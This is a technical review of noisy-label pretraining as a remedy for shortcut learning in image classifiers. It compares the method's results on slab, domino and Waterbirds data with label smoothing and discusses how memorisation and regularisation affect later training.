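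Bender and colleagues tested UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, on Camelyon17. Its average group accuracy was 70.6 per cent when they trained only a new final layer and 67.9 per cent when they fine-tuned the whole model, compared with 55.3 per cent for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. CFKD raised the UNI scores to 75.2 and 70.6 per cent respectively, but it raised the ResNet-18's score to 78.7 per cent, higher than both.

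## Pretraining on noisy labels: the method and its results

Noisy-label pretraining trains a network on partly wrong labels first and then on the correct ones. Vashisht and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for simplicity bias in a NeurIPS workshop paper in November 2024. Like pretraining on ImageNet, it changes the starting weights for the final round of training, but it needs no extra images, group labels or knowledge of the shortcut. It worked best on synthetic data, where networks came to use several features instead of one. On images, it had little effect in some tests and made networks less accurate in others. Label smoothing, a simpler change to the labels, did about as well or better wherever Vashisht and colleagues tested it alone.

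### The two-stage procedure

The procedure works as follows:

1. Flip the labels of a random 10 per cent of the training examples.
2. Train a network on these labels until it fits most of them, including the wrong ones.
3. Restore the correct labels and train again, starting from the weights reached in step 2.

Vashisht and colleagues compared the result with the same kind of network trained once, from random weights, on the correct labels.

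On Waterbirds, step 1 gives about 480 of the 4,795 training images a wrong label. If every background matches its bird, the background and the bird's shape each agree with the noisy labels on 90 per cent of images. If 95 per cent of backgrounds match, the background agrees on 86 per cent and the shape still agrees on 90. Neither feature explains the wrong labels, so the network can fit them only by memorising details of individual photographs. The wrong labels therefore do not teach the network the bird's shape, and any benefit has to come from how memorising changes the weights.

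Step 2 has to run long enough for the network to fit the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained on partly wrong labels. The network first fits all the correctly labelled examples but not the wrongly labelled ones. Stopping at that point would produce a network much like one with standard training. Vashisht and colleagues report high training accuracy on the noisy labels, but not the number of epochs or the share of wrong labels that each network fitted.

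All the networks were small and fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Training used SGD, and the activation function was ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

| Data | Layers | Hidden units per layer | Learning rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slab data | 2 | 100 and 200 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Dominoes with clothing | 3 or 4 | 10 | 0.01 | 3 |
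| Other dominoes | 4 | 10, or 50 in one test | 0.01 | Not stated |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 20 | 0.05 | 10 |

### Slab data

The slab data had one linear feature and three slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Vashisht and colleagues randomly rotated the data, so no input to the network corresponded to a single feature. The table shows percentage accuracy after they shuffled one feature, with the spread over ten runs. They did not report a result for the fourth feature.

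| Training | Linear feature shuffled | Second feature shuffled | Third feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.3 ± 1.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy-label pretraining | 64.2 ± 6.8 | 91.6 ± 4.3 | 97.1 ± 2.2 |

With standard training, the networks used only the linear feature. After noisy-label pretraining, they still relied mainly on it, following it on about 72 per cent of the examples where it conflicted with the other features. All the networks classified every training example and every ordinary test example correctly. This is the best evidence for the method, because the networks used more features without losing accuracy.

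Different random flips also led to different decision boundaries, whereas standard training produced nearly the same boundary each time. Vashisht and colleagues suggest combining several such networks to get more robust predictions, but they did not test this, and a simple majority vote could make the predictions rely on the shortcut again. If nine networks each independently followed the linear feature on 72 per cent of the conflicting examples, the majority would follow it on 92 per cent, and accuracy with the linear feature shuffled would fall back to about 54 per cent.

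### Domino images

The domino images had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top. Depending on the dataset, the lower half was a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a photograph of a car or a truck. The lower half always matched the label. The top digit also always matched it in one version of each dataset, but in another it matched in only 95 per cent of images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after shuffling one half.

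| Lower half and network | Top digit matches label | Standard, top shuffled | Standard, lower shuffled | Noisy, top shuffled | Noisy, lower shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 3 layers | 100% | 52.5 | 98.3 | 53.6 | 88.6 |
| Clothing, 4 layers | 100% | 52.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 | 87.6 |
| Digits, 10 units | 100% | 50.9 | 99.8 | 53.2 | 98.3 |
| Digits, 50 units | 100% | 50.2 | 99.7 | 49.9 | 99.5 |
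| Photographs | 100% | 50.9 | 99.8 | 51.4 | 99.6 |
| Clothing, 3 layers | 95% | 93.1 | 56.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Clothing, 4 layers | 95% | 92.5 | 56.8 | 84.4 | 56.9 |
| Digits, 10 units | 95% | 89.0 | 59.8 | 90.8 | 57.0 |
| Digits, 50 units | 95% | 90.7 | 58.2 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Photographs | 95% | 54.6 | 87.1 | 53.5 | 92.3 |

When the top digit always matched, noisy-label pretraining barely reduced reliance on it. In the three-layer network for clothing, accuracy with the digits shuffled rose only from 52.5 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy with the clothing shuffled changed much more, falling from 98.3 to 88.6 per cent, which Vashisht and colleagues take as a sign that the network had begun to use the clothing.

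Most of that fall probably reflects ordinary mistakes. Vashisht and colleagues do not give the accuracy on unaltered test images, but it should be about 92 per cent, because the two shuffled scores add up to 142 per cent instead of 150. On conflicting images, the share of the network's answers that matched the clothing rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. Random errors on 8 per cent of images would have raised that share to about 12 per cent, even if the network made no new use of the clothing.

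With digits in the lower half, the network with 10 hidden units per layer gained two points and the one with 50 gained none. With photographs, the gain was half a point.

The clothing result reversed when the top digit matched in only 95 per cent of images. The 5 per cent of mismatches were enough for the network to learn the clothing under standard training. Accuracy was 93.1 per cent with the digits shuffled and 56.5 per cent with the clothing shuffled, so the network relied mainly on the clothing. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a small share of mismatched dominoes is enough for a network to learn good features for the harder half.

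A remedy therefore had little left to correct, and noisy-label pretraining lowered the score with the digits shuffled to 81.2 per cent. The score with the clothing shuffled rose by less than a point. It would have risen by about as much as the other score fell if the network had simply switched from the clothing to the digits, so the network seems to have become worse at classifying new images in general. The two scores suggest an ordinary accuracy of about 88 per cent, compared with nearly 100 for standard training. Accuracy on the training images rose from 98.5 to 99.9 per cent, as one would expect if the network had memorised more of them.

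The photographs were too hard for these small networks to learn from the exceptions. With standard training, the networks still relied on the digits but fitted all the training images, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Noisy-label pretraining made them more dependent on the digits in this test. Accuracy with the photographs shuffled rose from 87.1 to 92.3 per cent, close to the 95 per cent that a network would score by reading only the digit, and training accuracy fell to 96.2 per cent.

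At 95 per cent, the only gains were with digits in both halves, where accuracy with the top digit shuffled rose by about two points at both widths. Vashisht and colleagues do not report the spread of these results or of those with photographs.

### Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, noisy-label pretraining raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds (the out-group) and lowered it on birds with matching ones (the in-group). When every training background matched, out-group accuracy rose from 38.5 to 44.1 per cent, while in-group accuracy fell from 85.2 to 78.1 per cent. Because each group has 2,897 test images, the larger in-group loss lowered overall accuracy from 61.9 to 61.1 per cent.

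When 95 per cent of the training backgrounds matched, out-group accuracy rose less, from 44.4 to 46.9 per cent, while in-group accuracy fell about as much, from 84.1 to 77.8 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 64.3 to 62.4 per cent. On new images with the same share of matching backgrounds as the training set, accuracy would fall from 82.1 to 76.3 per cent.

Random guessing could produce these changes. Suppose the standard network from the first comparison kept 73 per cent of its answers, and in the remaining 27 per cent of cases ignored the image and answered "landbird" two times out of three. Its in-group accuracy would be 78.2 per cent and its out-group accuracy 44.1 per cent, almost exactly the same as after noisy-label pretraining. This doesn't prove that the networks were guessing. Accuracy for each of the four groups would help show whether they were, but Vashisht and colleagues report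 only the two combined figures.

All these networks also had lower overall accuracy than a program that always answers "landbird", which scores 77.8 per cent. They could probably learn very little about the birds. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, trained a shallow convolutional network on each feature separately. It classified backgrounds with 78.4 per cent accuracy but cut-out birds with only 60.4 per cent, while the much deeper ResNet-50 reached 96.2 per cent on the birds. A fully connected network is less suited to images than a convolutional one, which detects the same local patterns anywhere in the picture. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether noisy-label pretraining helps a small fully connected network to use the core feature.

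### Label smoothing as an alternative

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and the uniform distribution over classes. With two classes and a coefficient of 0.2, the target becomes 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for the other. The loss on an example with margin m is then

0.9·log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1·log(1 + e^m)

which is smallest when m is log 9, or about 2.2. Standard cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins, whereas this loss increases again once the margin passes 2.2.

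Vashisht and colleagues included label smoothing because they regard it as equivalent to adding noise to the labels. The smoothed loss does equal the average loss from flipping each label with a probability of 10 per cent, if the flips change at every step. In noisy-label pretraining the flips stay fixed, so the network can memorise the wrong labels, which it cannot do with label smoothing. Noise that changes during training may also have quite different effects. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that it leads simple regression networks to sparser solutions.

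On the slab data, label smoothing alone gave 75.0 per cent accuracy with the linear feature shuffled, compared with 64.2 per cent for noisy-label pretraining. Shuffling the second feature reduced accuracy to 92.9 per cent, and shuffling the third reduced it to 91.5 per cent, so the network used both. Training and ordinary test accuracy were again 100 per cent.

The next table compares the methods on Waterbirds, with all figures in per cent. The overall columns are the averages of the two groups.

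| Training | 100% match, in-group | 100% match, out-group | 100% match, overall | 95% match, in-group | 95% match, out-group | 95% match, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 38.5 | 61.9 | 84.1 | 44.4 | 64.3 |
| Noisy-label pretraining | 78.1 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Label smoothing, 0.2 | 84.4 | 43.5 | 64.0 | 83.4 | 49.1 | 66.3 |
| Both | 77.3 | 51.1 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

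When all the backgrounds matched, label smoothing raised out-group accuracy almost as much as noisy-label pretraining did, and it lowered in-group accuracy by less than one point, compared with seven for pretraining. When 95 per cent matched, label smoothing did better on both groups. It also takes only one round of training.

Combining the noisy first stage with label smoothing gave the highest out-group accuracy, 51.1 and 52.2 per cent. Compared with label smoothing alone, though, adding the noisy stage hardly changed overall accuracy in one case and lowered it by a point in the other. A coefficient of 0.1 gave results within about 1.5 points of those for 0.2. Results with label smoothing varied more between runs, with a spread of 3.6 points in out-group accuracy compared with less than one for standard training.

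Label smoothing may work by limiting the margin. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model in which the core feature always matched the label. The shortcut matched it 90 per cent of the time but had a signal ten times as strong, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. With standard cross-entropy, the model used the shortcut to classify the examples where it matched the label, and used the noise to memorise the rest. After 50,000 epochs, its accuracy was still below 50 per cent on data where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label.

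A model that uses the shortcut has larger margins on ordinary examples than on exceptions, because the shortcut helps on ordinary examples and hurts on exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that if there are more examples than input dimensions, a linear model can have the same margin on every example only if it uses the core feature alone. They therefore proposed losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. The smoothed loss has this shape, as does cross-entropy with a penalty on the squared score, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter gradient starvation.

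In Puli and colleagues' tests, the squared-score penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8 to 80.5 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for Just Train Twice. When they chose the models without group labels, the penalty still raised it from 69.1 to 78.7 per cent. The figures are averages over only two random seeds, and the proof requires a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Even so, these results support controlling the margin more strongly than the Waterbirds results above support noisy-label pretraining, because the penalty improved on a much more accurate standard-training baseline.

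### The claims about diverse features and performance

Vashisht and colleagues concluded that noisy-label pretraining makes networks learn a broader and more complex set of features "without hurting performance". The slab results support this, but the image results mostly do not. Training accuracy stayed at 99.5 per cent or above in every test except the one with photographs and a 95 per cent match. But accuracy on new images fell by about 8 points on dominoes with clothing and by 7 points on Waterbirds with matching backgrounds, even though these images resembled the training data.

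Vashisht and colleagues also offered the first-layer weights as evidence of diverse features. For each pixel, they summed the squares of its outgoing weights and displayed the totals as an image. After noisy-label pretraining, the clothing area was brighter, which means its pixels had larger weights. Memorising individual images also requires large weights on the pixels that distinguish them, so the brighter area does not show that the network used the clothing to recognise the class. The shuffled accuracy of 53.6 per cent suggests that the clothing still had little influence on the network's answers.

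They also cite the larger spread between runs as a sign of diversity. On Waterbirds, though, out-group accuracy varied more with label smoothing alone than with noisy-label pretraining, with or without smoothing. Variation in accuracy can also come from unstable training, so it doesn't show that the networks used different features.

More varied features do not always make a network more robust. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 0 to 30 per cent of the labels flipped. They then kept its features fixed and fitted a new linear classifier for each of several other tasks. Noise spread the features over more directions, and 5 or 10 per cent noise slightly improved average accuracy on 14 tasks whose training and test images were of the same kind. But when the test images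 were in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, even 5 per cent noise lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. They found the same pattern with a CLIP model pretrained on 15 million captioned images after swapping some of the captions.

Chen and colleagues ran the closest large-scale test of noisy pretraining, but unlike Vashisht and colleagues, they never retrained the whole network on correct labels, and they tested changes of style instead of a known shortcut. Their results cast doubt on the idea that noisy pretraining generally helps with shifted data, but they don't rule out that such retraining could repair the damage.

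### Missing comparisons

The method appears to have no published replications or extensions. Vashisht and colleagues' paper has only one version, dated 7 November 2024, and ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists no later paper by Vashisht.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of extra training. The network pretrained on noisy labels is trained in two rounds and the baseline in one, and the paper does not report that the total number of steps was equal. Training time can matter by itself, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's test, where longer training made the harder feature more difficult to recover. A fair baseline would use correct labels in the first round and then start the second round in the same way as the pretrained network.

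A first stage without labels would be another useful control. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) used one to prepare networks for training on partly wrong labels. The networks first learned to recognise altered versions of the same image, then trained on the labels. They were more accurate and overfitted more slowly than networks that started from random weights. The study did not test shortcuts, but it shows that a first stage can help for reasons unrelated to memorising wrong labels. Vashisht and colleagues tried only one noise level, 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether more wrong labels would increase the effect.

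Label smoothing was the only other remedy they tested, although others apply to the same kind of data. Vasudeva and colleagues, for example, first train a very simple model, assuming it will learn the shortcut. They then train the main network, penalizing information its predictions share with the simple model's beyond what the label explains. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changes the activation function instead. Shah and colleagues had found that switching between standard activation functions made no difference, but in the 2025 paper, functions learned for the purpose steered fully connected networks towards either the digit or the photograph in images that combined the two.

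In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy on the same two Waterbirds training sets that Vashisht and colleagues later used. They used CLIP to map where each image matches the phrase "a photo of a bird", then penalised the network during training if its output was sensitive to pixels outside that area. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. When every training image's background matched its bird type, the method raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, from 34.3 to 56.7 per cent, and the average of the four group accuracies from 69.8 to 79.7 per cent. Unlike noisy-label pretraining, the method requires knowing that the label depends on the bird.

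The baseline in Petryk and colleagues' tests, a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training, also shows how much the choice of network matters. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.1 per cent with 95 per cent of backgrounds matching. Vashisht and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, but after noisy-label pretraining it cannot have been higher than 46.9 per cent, the average over the mismatched birds. Nobody has shown whether the method would improve a convolutional or pretrained network. A pretrained network may already have good features for birds, and training it to memorise wrong labels could damage them.

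## Why weights that have memorised wrong labels lead to a different solution

Vashisht and colleagues suggest that their results arise because a network needs a complex decision boundary to fit wrong labels, and SGD does not return it to a simple one when the correct labels are restored. They did not test this explanation. Other researchers' experiments support it for plain SGD, but a network that stays near a complex solution has not necessarily learned the core feature. Common techniques such as momentum and weight decay also tend to move the network away from the complex solution.

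### How a network memorises wrong labels

Suppose every background in the bird example matches its bird and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A network that uses only the background then does best with scores of plus or minus log 9, or about 2.2. At those scores, each correctly labelled photograph pulls on the score with a strength of 0.1, and each wrongly labelled one pulls the opposite way with a strength of 0.9. Correctly labelled photographs outnumber the others nine to one, so the pulls on the background's weight and on the shape's weight both cancel. From then on, the network can only reduce the loss by memorising individual photographs.

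*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that training follows a similar sequence in a simplified model, where each example has a signal that determines its true label and a patch of random noise. Here γ measures how strongly the network has learned the signal, and ρ measures how strongly it has memorised one example's noise. The score in favour of the given label is roughly ρ + γ if that label is correct and ρ − γ if it is wrong. Early in training, γ is larger than every ρ, so the network gives the true answer even for wrongly labelled examples. Later, ρ overtakes γ on many of these examples, and the network fits their wrong labels. In a test with photographs of aeroplanes and cars, 20 per cent of them mislabelled, the network's answers depended on wings and the outlines of cars early in training, and later on scattered details, including noise in the backgrounds.

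Memorising wrong labels can take much longer than learning the common features. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks trained with 20 per cent label noise still predicted the true label for 96 per cent of the corrupted examples after five epochs. Memorisation was not half complete until around epoch 20. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted wrong labels before correct ones on arithmetic problems, and on handwritten digits, when every training step used the whole dataset.

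Regularisation techniques, which discourage complex solutions, can interfere with this first stage. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) found that networks memorised random labels less well when trained with any of three common techniques: label smoothing, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or weight decay (which penalises large weights).

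### Training on random labels first

The most direct test of whether later training undoes memorisation comes from Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They are a different team from the one that proposed Just Train Twice, and they were not looking for a remedy for shortcuts. They wanted to know whether SGD finds simple solutions from any starting weights. Their procedure was as follows:

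1. Make several copies of every training image and set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give each copy a random label, so that copies of the same image usually have different labels.
3. Train a network from random weights with plain SGD until it fits all these labels, or until it stops improving.
4. Starting from the resulting weights, train on the original images with their correct labels.

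They compared the result with networks trained from random weights on the correct labels. They tested four image networks (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet40) on four datasets, using five random seeds for each combination. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, CINIC-10 has 90,000, and a restricted version of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, has about 123,000.

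With plain SGD, nearly all the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, whether or not they had first memorised random labels, but those that had did worse on new images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 84.8 to 56.0 per cent. The largest drops, about 40 points, were on CIFAR-100. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image lowered accuracy further.

In a small demonstration with two well-separated clusters of points in a plane, a network trained from random weights learned a simple decision boundary roughly midway between the clusters. A network that had first memorised random labels classified all the points correctly, but its boundary was unnecessarily complex and passed close to some of them. On real images, ResNet-50 was also easier to fool with tiny alterations after random-label pretraining, which suggests that its boundary ran closer to the images.

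These results support the claim that plain SGD does not undo a complex solution. They provide no evidence that such a solution uses better features, since it was much worse at recognising new images. The starting point was also more extreme than in noisy-label pretraining. With ten classes, about 90 per cent of random labels are wrong, while Vashisht and colleagues flipped only 10 per cent.

### Why plain SGD stays close to its starting weights

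Liu and colleagues measured how far each network's weights moved during training. They divided the size of the change by the size of the final weights:

d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights before and after. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.95 when training on correct labels began from random weights and 0.21 when it began from the memorising ones. The network could therefore fit the correct labels with a fairly small change, even though nine out of ten labels were different from before.

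Once the network fits every label by a wide margin, each example's gradient is close to zero, so plain SGD barely changes the weights. Random differences between batches also have little effect, because every batch has almost no gradient. The loss does not penalise a complex boundary that gives the right answers.

After noisy-label pretraining, there is probably even less pressure on the weights to change, because only a tenth of the labels differ between the stages and the network already fits the rest. On Waterbirds, the images whose labels change, about 480 of them, would produce nearly all the gradient at the start of the second stage. The network could fit their restored labels by strengthening its response to the background, learning the shape or memorising the labels. Both the background and the shape predict the correct labels of these images, so restoring the labels does not favour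 the shape.

### How regularisation can erase the memorised solution

Liu and colleagues also repeated the second stage with three common techniques: data augmentation, momentum and weight decay. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the images, and momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

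| Training on correct labels | From random weights | From memorising weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Data augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Each technique alone removed most of the damage, and any two together brought the results within a point of each other. Momentum alone did nearly as well, although people don't usually consider it regularisation. At the usual setting of 0.9, it can make the total movement in a consistent direction ten times as large, so bigger steps may partly explain its effect. Liu and colleagues used standard schedules, which lower the learning rate in stages during training, and noted that an unusually large rate might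 also help plain SGD escape a bad start.

Weight decay removes the starting weights more directly. At every step it shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty. In these experiments, the learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, the penalty was 0.0005 and each epoch had about 391 steps. If the gradient did not counteract the decay, those 150 epochs would shrink a weight to about 5 per cent of its original size (a factor of e^(−2.9)) without momentum, and to practically nothing with it.

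The measured distances are consistent with this. With all three techniques, the distance from the memorising weights to the final ones was 12.4. The formula divides by the size of the final weights, so the memorising weights must have been between 11 and 13 times as large as the final ones.

The usual regularisation may therefore also erase the effect that noisy-label pretraining depends on. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues measured ordinary test accuracy and did not test for shortcuts. Vashisht and colleagues trained with SGD and no explicit regularisation, which is when the starting weights should matter most.

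Retraining on correct labels may not always fully erase the effect of wrong ones. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to noisy-label pretraining. They replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels with random ones, trained a network on them, then trained it again on the full dataset with correct labels. They paired four kinds of network with four image datasets, from handwritten digits to a small version of ImageNet. More noise in the first stage led to lower final test accuracy, even when that stage used all the images.

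The remedies were tested in the most difficult case, where the first stage used only 10 per cent of the images and half of the labels were random. Weight decay helped and data augmentation recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a gap remained. The squared-score penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed against gradient starvation did not help. The most effective single method was to move the weights 80 per cent of the way back to their initial values before the second stage.

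So some effect of a noisy start can survive regularisation, but the effect Lee and colleagues measured was a loss of accuracy. Resetting the weights may also remove useful features. In Shah and colleagues' slab experiment, a network that had learned the harder features largely stopped using them after the researchers mixed its weights equally with random ones.

### An experiment to test the explanation

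The cheapest test would repeat the slab experiment, where noisy-label pretraining gave its clearest gain, and add regularisation to the second stage. It would compare three starting points:

- random weights;
- weights from a first stage with correct labels;
- weights from a first stage with 10 per cent of labels flipped.

Networks would train on the correct labels from each of these starting points, with plain SGD, with momentum, with several strengths of weight decay and with small random changes to the inputs. All networks should take the same total number of steps, so those starting from random weights would need a longer second stage.

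Every regularised network needs a comparison with one trained from random weights with the same regularisation, because regularisation alone can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. For example, a strong weight penalty greatly lowered worst-group accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' tests of standard training on Waterbirds. The learning rate can also affect this reliance. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across several datasets, networks and optimisers.

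The main measure would be accuracy after the linear feature is shuffled. With plain SGD, this should again be about 64 per cent after noisy-label pretraining and 50 per cent after standard training. If regularisation erases the effect, the first figure should fall towards 50 per cent as weight decay gets stronger, and the weights should end up further from their values at the start of the second stage. If accuracy stays near 64 per cent even though the weights have moved far from those values, the network is not simply trapped near its starting point. If a first stage with correct labels produces the same gain, the wrong labels were not the cause.

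Vashisht and colleagues' result varied by 6.8 points between runs. If other settings vary as much, 20 runs per setting would give a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between two settings, which is small enough to detect a halving of the 14-point gain. The next step would be to train a ResNet on Waterbirds with normal regularisation and report accuracy for each of the four groups.

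### What networks learn from random labels

Memorising random labels also changes the weights in a way that depends on the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the first layer learns the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. In small patches of a photograph, for example, one component might be overall brightness and another the contrast between left and right.

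When a network is trained on random labels, the covariance matrix of its first-layer weights has, on average over many runs, the same principal directions as that of the data. This has been proved for normally distributed inputs and initial weights with no preferred direction. Random labels do not favour any direction either, so any preference that appears during training must come from the inputs. The proof does not determine how large the weights become along each direction. In experiments, they were larger along directions in which the data varied more, but only up to a point, beyond which they were smaller.

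This alignment can make later training faster. Maennel and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then on different images from the same collection. They rescaled the weights between the stages, because larger weights can speed up training on their own. Many networks still learned the second set faster than networks with random starting weights. In a small convolutional network, replacing the trained first-layer weights with random ones that had the same covariance reproduced almost all of the gain, so little of it depended on the particular weights that had memorised the labels.

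Useful starting weights can even be calculated from the images alone. After 100 training steps, a network with three convolutional layers initialised this way reached 40 per cent test accuracy, compared with 31 per cent from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 3 points (56 and 53 per cent).

A network can train faster without relying less on a shortcut. Principal components depend only on the images, and in Waterbirds the background fills much of each picture, so alignment could make both the background and the bird easier to learn. Alignment also seems unlikely to explain the gain on slab data, because if the four features vary by similar amounts, no direction stands out for the first layer to align with.

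The later layers can become worse starting points. In some of Maennel and colleagues' experiments, many units in these layers stopped responding to most images soon after the switch to new labels. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example, its weights receive no gradient and it may never recover, which leaves the network with fewer working units for the new task. This affected wider networks less. Vashisht and colleagues' domino networks mostly had only 10 units per layer, so inactive units might account for some of the accuracy the networks lost after noisy-label pretraining. Counting the units that still respond after each stage would test this.

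Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, also found that the damage from label noise occurs late in the network. They compared two sets of features by checking whether images that are close together in one are also close together in the other. For each of N images, they found its nearest neighbour according to features A, then ranked how close that neighbour was according to features B. The information imbalance is

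Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B).

The measure is near 0 if A predicts which images are close in B, and near 1 if A gives no information about B. Umar and colleagues applied it to fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer was almost the same whether the training labels were clean or moderately noisy. The noise mainly affected the step from that layer to the output scores. In narrow networks, noisy labels led to slightly more informative features than clean labels did.

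If this also holds for noisy-label pretraining, the method should change the hidden features of wide networks very little. The results on domino images with digits in both halves fit this prediction, since the network with 10 units per layer gained two points and the one with 50 gained none. The slab result fits less well, because the largest gain came from networks with 100 and 200 units in their hidden layers. The measure also does not distinguish information about the core feature from information about the shortcut.

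Completely random labels did more harm. Umar and colleagues trained a new classifier on the hidden features of networks that had memorised random labels for handwritten digits, and it was less accurate than a classifier trained on the features of an untrained network with random weights. Training on random labels can therefore speed up later learning and still leave features that are worse for the final task.

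Networks that memorise also differ from one another in arbitrary ways. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks with different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too. Memorisation can produce varied decision boundaries even when the labels contain nothing useful to learn. Vashisht and colleagues took such variety after noisy-label pretraining as a sign that networks had learned diverse features, but it may have come from memorisation.

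### Label noise throughout training

Noise that continues during training can have the opposite effect to noise used only at the start. Label-noise SGD draws new label errors at every step. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) showed in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that label-noise SGD can move a network out of the kind of solution where plain SGD stays.

Leaving out the ordinary differences between batches, each step changes the weights θ to

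θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ) + (η/B)·Σ εᵢ∇fᵢ(θ)

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the correct labels, B is the batch size, fᵢ is the network's output for example i and εᵢ is the random error in its label. The sum runs over the batch. When the network fits every correct label, the middle term vanishes but the last one does not, so the weights keep moving randomly around the solution.

This random movement favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. When the learning rate η is small, the weights have a variance of about λ/2 in each direction that affects the outputs, where λ = ησ²/B, σ² is the variance of the label errors and B is the batch size. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, this raises the average loss by h/2 times the variance, or λh/4. The total increase is λ/4 times the sum of the curvatures, and the weights gradually drift to where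 it is smaller. Damian and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty of this kind, which penalises the sharpest directions more heavily at larger learning rates.

They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a version of Liu and colleagues' procedure to produce a poor starting point. The network fitted all the correct training labels but had a test accuracy of only 48 per cent. They then continued training without weight decay or data augmentation, flipping each label with a probability of 20 per cent at every step. Test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of an ordinary network trained from random weights.

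*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* describes another effect of continuing noise. In a wide linear network, the noise gradually shrinks the first-layer weights, and the network moves out of a regime where its weights hardly change from their initial values and can then learn features that match the task. A ResNet-18 trained with such noise from the start was about 1.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained without it.

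Better test accuracy and flatter solutions do not necessarily mean less simplicity bias. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* that label-noise SGD can make a two-layer network as simple as possible. With a small enough learning rate, every unit ends up computing the same linear feature of the training inputs, whatever the starting weights. The proof requires a particular type of smooth activation function and at least as many input dimensions as training examples, so it does not cover the ReLU networks in the slab experiment. The result still suggests that continuing label noise could strengthen reliance on a simple shortcut.

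The slab results for label smoothing suggest the opposite. Label smoothing has the same average loss as fresh flips at every step but lacks the random movement that pushes weights towards flat solutions. It raised accuracy with the linear feature shuffled to 75.0 per cent. Adding fresh flips to the second stage of the slab experiment would show which effect is stronger. Accuracy with the linear feature shuffled should fall towards 50 per cent if the random movement makes the network simpler, and rise towards 75 per cent if the limit on the margin matters more.

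## Evidence that label noise can strengthen shortcuts

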